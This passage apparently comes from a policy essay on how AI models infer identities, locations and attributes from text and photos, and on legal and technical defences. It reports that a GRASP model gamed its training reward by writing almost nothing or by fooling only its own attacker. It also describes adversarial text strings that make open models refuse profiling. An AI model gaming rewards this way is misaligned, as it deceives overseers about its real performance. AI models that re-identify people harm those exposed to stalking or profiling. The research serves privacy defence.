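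The law also strongly protects publishing facts. In 2016 a blogger called Publius posted the home addresses and phone numbers of California legislators who had voted for new gun laws. A state official ordered the details removed under a law protecting officials, but a federal judge blocked the order the following year, partly because the details were already public. By contrast, a federal district court refused to strike down Daniel's Law in November 2024, though the data brokers appealed.

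These cases are hard to reconcile with practical obscurity, which assumes that gathering scattered public facts can do new harm. A doxxing law is safer from a First Amendment challenge if it requires intent to frighten or harm, as California's does. The Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that a state can punish threats only if the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would take them as threats.

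Rules about conduct face fewer obstacles. An employer who rejects a woman because a model guessed that she was pregnant cannot defend the decision as free speech. In 2021 an Illinois court allowed a case against Clearview to continue, finding that the state's interest in privacy justified requiring consent before the company turned a photograph into a faceprint. This suggests a state could regulate some inferences before anyone publishes them. Developers might also argue that publishing weights is speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but nobody can read a file of weights as they read code, so the comparison may not hold.

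### Proving what happened on a private computer

Punishing an inference requires evidence that somebody made it. A stalker who ran a geolocation model such as Geo-ADAPT offline would leave no record with a search company. If the police seized his laptop, they might find the victim's photographs, the model and a saved conversation with it. But he could have deleted the conversation or encrypted the disk, and he could claim that he recognised the street himself.

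If investigators gave the same photograph to the same model and it produced the right address, this would show only that the suspect could have found the address that way. Prosecutors face the same difficulty under Section 171, because they have to prove that the person actually re-identified the data. Owning a capable model is not evidence of guilt, since millions of people have downloaded one.

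Offences based on what a stalker does after finding the victim's address avoid most of this problem. Messages, visits and posts leave traces, and a stalking charge does not depend on how he found the address. Police should still look for evidence of the search, because it can show planning. But these offences apply only once he has approached or threatened the victim.

Businesses are easier to investigate. A company that profiles a million customers has to store the results, use them to set prices and employ people who know about it. A regulator can demand the records. It can also create test customers who are identical except for what their messages imply about their income, and compare the prices the company offers them. If the prices differ consistently, the regulator has good evidence of profiling, whichever model the company used.

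### The five test cases

| Test case | Product bans | Use bans and licences | Individual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stalker** | Could remove tools sold for finding people, but not general models | Do not normally apply to private use | Can punish threats, stalking and doxxing, but rarely a search he keeps to himself |
| **Profiling business** | Little effect, since it can use a general model | The best fit, but EU law leaves much pricing and tenant screening uncovered | Could reach staff who re-identify data, but not most profiling |
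| **Vendor** | The best fit if the product's purpose is clear, though vendors abroad may ignore the ban | Customers may lose the right to use the product | Could punish sellers if a new law made the sale a crime, as Britain's does for nudifiers |
| **Dataset publisher** | Little effect | Could require recipients to get permission before attempting re-identification | Section 171 may deter recipients in Britain, but not anonymous attackers abroad |
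| **State agency** | No effect on an agency that adapts its own model | Can require advance approval for police searches, but the AI Act excludes national security | Foreign officials are unlikely to face trial |

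## Protecting the data that inference works on

Nobody can control a model that runs on a stranger's laptop, but the model still needs a post, photograph or record to work from. The people who hold this material can change it before they publish it, or limit who gets it, without the cooperation of the person running the model. A hospital can rewrite its interview transcripts, someone can edit a photo before posting it, and a search company can decide who may use its service in bulk.

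### Six defences against re-identification

Wen and Li tested six defences on 143 of their synthetic interviews. They chose only interviews where at least one of 12 model configurations had already identified the person, so the 75.1% identification rate before any defence is not an estimate for people in general. Five of the defences changed the text, and the sixth instead instructed the model not to identify anyone.

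| Defence | Characters changed | Correct identifications (average of 12 configurations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names and similar identifiers | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask them, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Paraphrase risky passages | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Redact risky passages | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Substitute false details | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Instruct the model to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% |

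The interviews were masked with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that looks for names, places and other standard identifiers. It missed most of the useful clues, because a job, a project and a span of years can point to one person without a name. After masking, at least one attacking model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Kimi K3 alone reached 85.3%, so the combined figure must be higher unless Kimi K3 identified everyone that the other models did.

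A larger model analyzed the earlier attacks, including their search queries, and marked the text that had revealed people's identities. Wen and Li then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to make similar choices. It marked 2.7% of the text, down from 8.2% before fine-tuning, and redacting those passages more than halved the identification rate. But the training examples came from the same attackers used in the test, and a new attacker might use different clues.

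Substituting false details worked about as well and stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. Some reasoning models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. Wen and Li helped this defence by supplying a list of true facts about each person, which a real publisher might lack. A false detail could also lead an attacker to a stranger who happens to fit it.

The privacy instruction had the largest average effect, but the effect varied widely between models. Kimi K3's success rate fell from 97% to 7%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 43% to 48%. An attacker who runs a downloaded model also writes its instructions and can leave this one out. The instruction is more useful to a company that wants to stop its own analysts from identifying people by accident.

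Even then, the company would have to check more than the final answers. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already retrieved it. In 58%, the model still described the person in detail. One answer withheld a scientist's name but gave their field, their unusual job title and the two institutions where they worked, enough for anyone to look them up.

### Can people judge what they reveal?

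People can remove risky passages from their posts only if they notice them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well 240 Americans could do so. Each participant read four short texts and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes. Only one attribute could be inferred from each text, and participants identified it 48% of the time. Random ratings would have identified it 40% of the time, because two of the five possible ratings counted as a yes. Participants noticed clues to location most often (67%) and clues to occupation least often (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

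The researchers then told the participants which attribute each text revealed and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. People often changed the wording but left the clue in place. One participant tried to hide a writer's education by deleting a mention of careers, but kept the word "MBA". Another succeeded by replacing "MBA" with "my degree".

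In a sample of 124 rewrites, making a detail more general succeeded 67% of the time, while paraphrasing succeeded 37% of the time. The sample was deliberately chosen to include many successful rewrites, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. People might try harder with their own posts, but normally nobody would tell them which attribute to hide.

### Small models as defenders

A writer can anonymise a draft privately by running a small model on their own computer. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) trained such a model with a method they call SEAL, described in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*.

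The researchers first had GPT-4o play three roles on synthetic comments. The attacker guessed the writer's attributes, the anonymiser rewrote the comment to hide what the attacker had guessed, and the judge scored how well the rewrite kept the original meaning. They then trained Llama 3 8B on records of up to three such rounds to teach it all three roles. Finally, they trained it on pairs of rewrites to prefer the one that hid more while keeping the text at least as useful. The model can attack and revise its own rewrites without sending the text to another company.

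GPT-4 correctly inferred 62.5% of the attributes from comments by people who were not in the training data. After three rounds of anonymisation with SEAL, it inferred 26.3%. Its accuracy on location fell from 46% to under 1%, but its guesses about age did not get worse. The utility score, which averages readability, meaning and absence of invented facts, fell from 1 to 0.86. In one example, SEAL changed "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" to "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which removed the hint that the writer was a programmer but also lost the joke.

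Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, replaced the last stage of SEAL with reinforcement learning, using the same comparison between attempts as GeoVista's developers. Their model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, writes eight versions of each comment. A frozen copy of the model attacks and judges each version, which earns

privacy = 0.7 × (1 − share of attributes guessed) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence)

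reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility

If the attacker guesses one of four attributes with confidence 0.8, and the utility is 0.8, the privacy score is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.585 and the reward is about 0.61. A rewrite that loses too much meaning, or is less than half or more than twice the original length, gets a reward of −1. Without the length rule, the model learnt to protect privacy by writing almost nothing, which made the text useless.

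The reward penalises a rewrite for any confident guess by the attacker, even a wrong one. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised only correct guesses, the model learnt to disguise clues just well enough to fool its own attacker, and a stronger attacker could still use them. The table shows how often that stronger attacker, GLM-5, was right after each kind of rewrite. The hard texts imply personal information through context instead of stating it.

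| Text | Correct guesses, ordinary texts | Utility | Correct guesses, hard texts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Rewritten with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.88 | 45.4% | 0.88 |
| SEAL, most private | 24.4% | 0.70 | 36.9% | 0.73 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.82 | 37.9% | 0.78 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.68 | 33.2% | 0.71 |

The small models hid more than Claude did but changed the text more. At GRASP's most private setting, ordinary texts kept a readability score of 0.98 while their score for meaning fell to 0.42, so the result reads well but its meaning has often changed. GRASP covers only eight attributes, and nobody has tested it on others, such as health or politics. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh acknowledge that someone could use the model to profile people, since it has learnt to guess their attributes.

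### Knowing what to hide

An anonymiser works much better when it is told which kinds of detail to look for. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RAT-Bench*, using synthetic conversations based on US census records. An attacker succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to have better than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person out of the US population. An attack-and-rewrite method like the one behind SEAL, run with GPT-4.1, left 2% of people identifiable when it had the full list of 15 kinds of detail and the text stated them plainly. When it had only five of the 15, it left 44% identifiable.

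In tests of 12 ordinary anonymisation tools, attackers re-identified an average of 44% of people when the text stated details in standard form and 69% when it used slang or unusual formats. When the text merely implied the details, the tools reduced the rate only from 32% to 28%. Microsoft's Azure tool left the fewest people identifiable overall, but it often removed harmless text.

Anonymization tools can do worse in languages other than English. Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, found that Presidio destroyed much of the text in Bahasa Malaysia and still left 40% of people identifiable. Two tools based on a language model left 23% and 29% identifiable and damaged the text far less. A regulator should therefore be wary of accepting a tool for local records because it did well in American tests.

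*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes AURA, an anonymization method that uses two models. The first searches the web to work out which details could identify a person. The second masks those details and writes several possible replacements, and the system keeps the version that leaks least. Li, Wen and Li tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews in which an earlier attack had identified the interviewee or a small group, such as a paper's authors. Depending on the attacker, Microsoft's anonymization tool Presidio left 26 to 40 of the 53 identifiable, while AURA left at most seven.

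AURA preserved 72% to 76% of the pairs linking a fact about an interviewee's background to something they said. Researchers need these pairs to study, for example, whether teachers trust AI less than programmers do. The rewriting worked with Qwen3.5 27B, which a hospital could run itself, but the first step would still send clues about its patients to a search company.

### Cloaking text and photographs

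Another approach is to add text that makes the attacker's model refuse to profile the writer. Yan and colleagues combined anonymisation with a short string of such text at the end of a post, which cut correct guesses by open models from around 50% to below 5%. Finding the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which open-weight models provide. But anyone who notices the odd ending can delete it before running the model.

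Image cloaks usually add faint noise to a photograph. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why they often fail against models they were not tuned on. Noise too faint for people to see may be too weak to work, and the substitute model that developers use to tune it may rely on different clues from the attacker's model.

*GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mostly edits the clues that give away an image's location. One model lists the clues, and another erases or replaces those objects, starting with small, revealing ones such as street signs. The system adds noise only where editing is not enough. After each change, it checks that the main subject is intact and that the first model can no longer name the country.

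GeoCloak cut the rate of correct city guesses across 11 attackers from 41.2% to 9.9%. The best earlier cloak left it at 19.7% and visibly damaged the pictures. GeoCloak also worked on models it had not used during editing. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest attacker, fell from 51.3% to 13.8%, and the rate for the small model GeoVista fell from 35.2% to 11.1%. Models warned that a picture might contain false clues guessed correctly 15.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% without the warning. Fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on cloaked pictures raised its accuracy on them from 6.4% to 11.3%, compared with 24.5% on the originals.

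Processing a typical picture took eight minutes and cost 32 cents, which is reasonable for one photo of a new home but not for everything someone posts. Wu and colleagues left out pictures dominated by famous landmarks. A stalker who already knows the target's city could tell the model to ignore signs that suggest another country. If many people replaced street signs in their photos, journalists and rescue workers would find it harder to trust the pictures they rely on.

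### Controlling access to data

The publisher of a sensitive dataset can keep it on its own servers and let approved researchers analyse it there. This stops most casual attackers and leaves a record of who used the data, but it also keeps out people who might find a problem with it. Because anyone could download Anthropic's interviews, Li was able to discover that they were identifiable. Restrictions on Malaysian census data prevented Chew and colleagues from releasing their test, so other researchers can't easily check or reuse it. Synthetic data partly avoids this problem, and Krčo and colleagues have published theirs, but historians and doctors can't use it to learn what real people said.

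Websites can limit scraping, the automated copying of their pages. This would make it harder to build a collection like the 89,000 Hacker News accounts that Lermen and colleagues searched, but it wouldn't stop a stalker from copying a few posts by hand. In 2023 Reddit began charging for large-scale access to its data and cut off Pushshift, an archive that many academics had used. Requiring visitors to log in would block more scrapers, but someone with a rare illness might never find the forum where other patients discuss it.

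Search services may be a better place to intervene, because finding the right page was the main bottleneck in Wen and Li's attacks. When they reran Kimi K3 without search, it identified the person in only 25% of the interviews where it had originally found the name in search results, but in 81% of those where it had used search to confirm a name it had already guessed. A small model probably stores fewer names, so it should depend more on search.

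A law could require companies that sell search to AI agents to verify their customers and investigate accounts that look up many private individuals. Such searches are hard to recognise, because a query about a biochemist with a particular fellowship could come from a stalker or a conference organiser. Since 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask search engines to remove some results from searches for their name, but this doesn't affect an attacker who doesn't yet know the name and searches for a description instead. Search companies would also have to keep logs to detect misuse, and these can reveal a lot about the people searching, as AOL's search histories did.

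These measures are easiest to justify for bulk access. Limits on downloading a million profiles, or on thousands of automated searches about private people, would affect a vendor or an agency much more than an ordinary reader. Researchers would need an exemption that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the company they are studying.

### The five test cases

| Test case | Changing the text or picture | Controlling access |
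|---|---|---|
| **Stalker** | Can protect new posts if the target acts before sharing them. | Has little effect on someone who needs a few posts and searches, though search logs may help the police. |
| **Profiling business** | Helps with public posts, but customers often have to give the business accurate information. | Has no effect on data the business already holds. |
| **Vendor** | Makes the product less accurate on protected material. | Can limit the bulk collection that many products depend on. |
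| **Dataset publisher** | The best fit, since the publisher can test and rewrite the data before release. | Works well, but excludes some outside researchers. |
| **State agency** | Can help critics who know how to use the tools. | Can slow foreign collection, but not an agency's use of its own records. |

### Old posts and lost detail

All these defences work best before publication. AOL withdrew its search histories within days, but Ko and colleagues still used them in their tests twenty years later. Copies of Pushshift's old Reddit files also still circulate. Deleting an old post may keep it out of future collections, but anyone who already has a copy can keep running better models on it each year. People also can't edit what others post about them, such as a friend's photo of their new house.

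New posts are often about the details that identify the writer. A nurse who asks how to report unsafe staffing on a small island's only maternity ward needs to mention the island, the ward and her job to get useful advice. An anonymiser could turn her question into a general one about problems at work, which would protect her but get her no useful advice.
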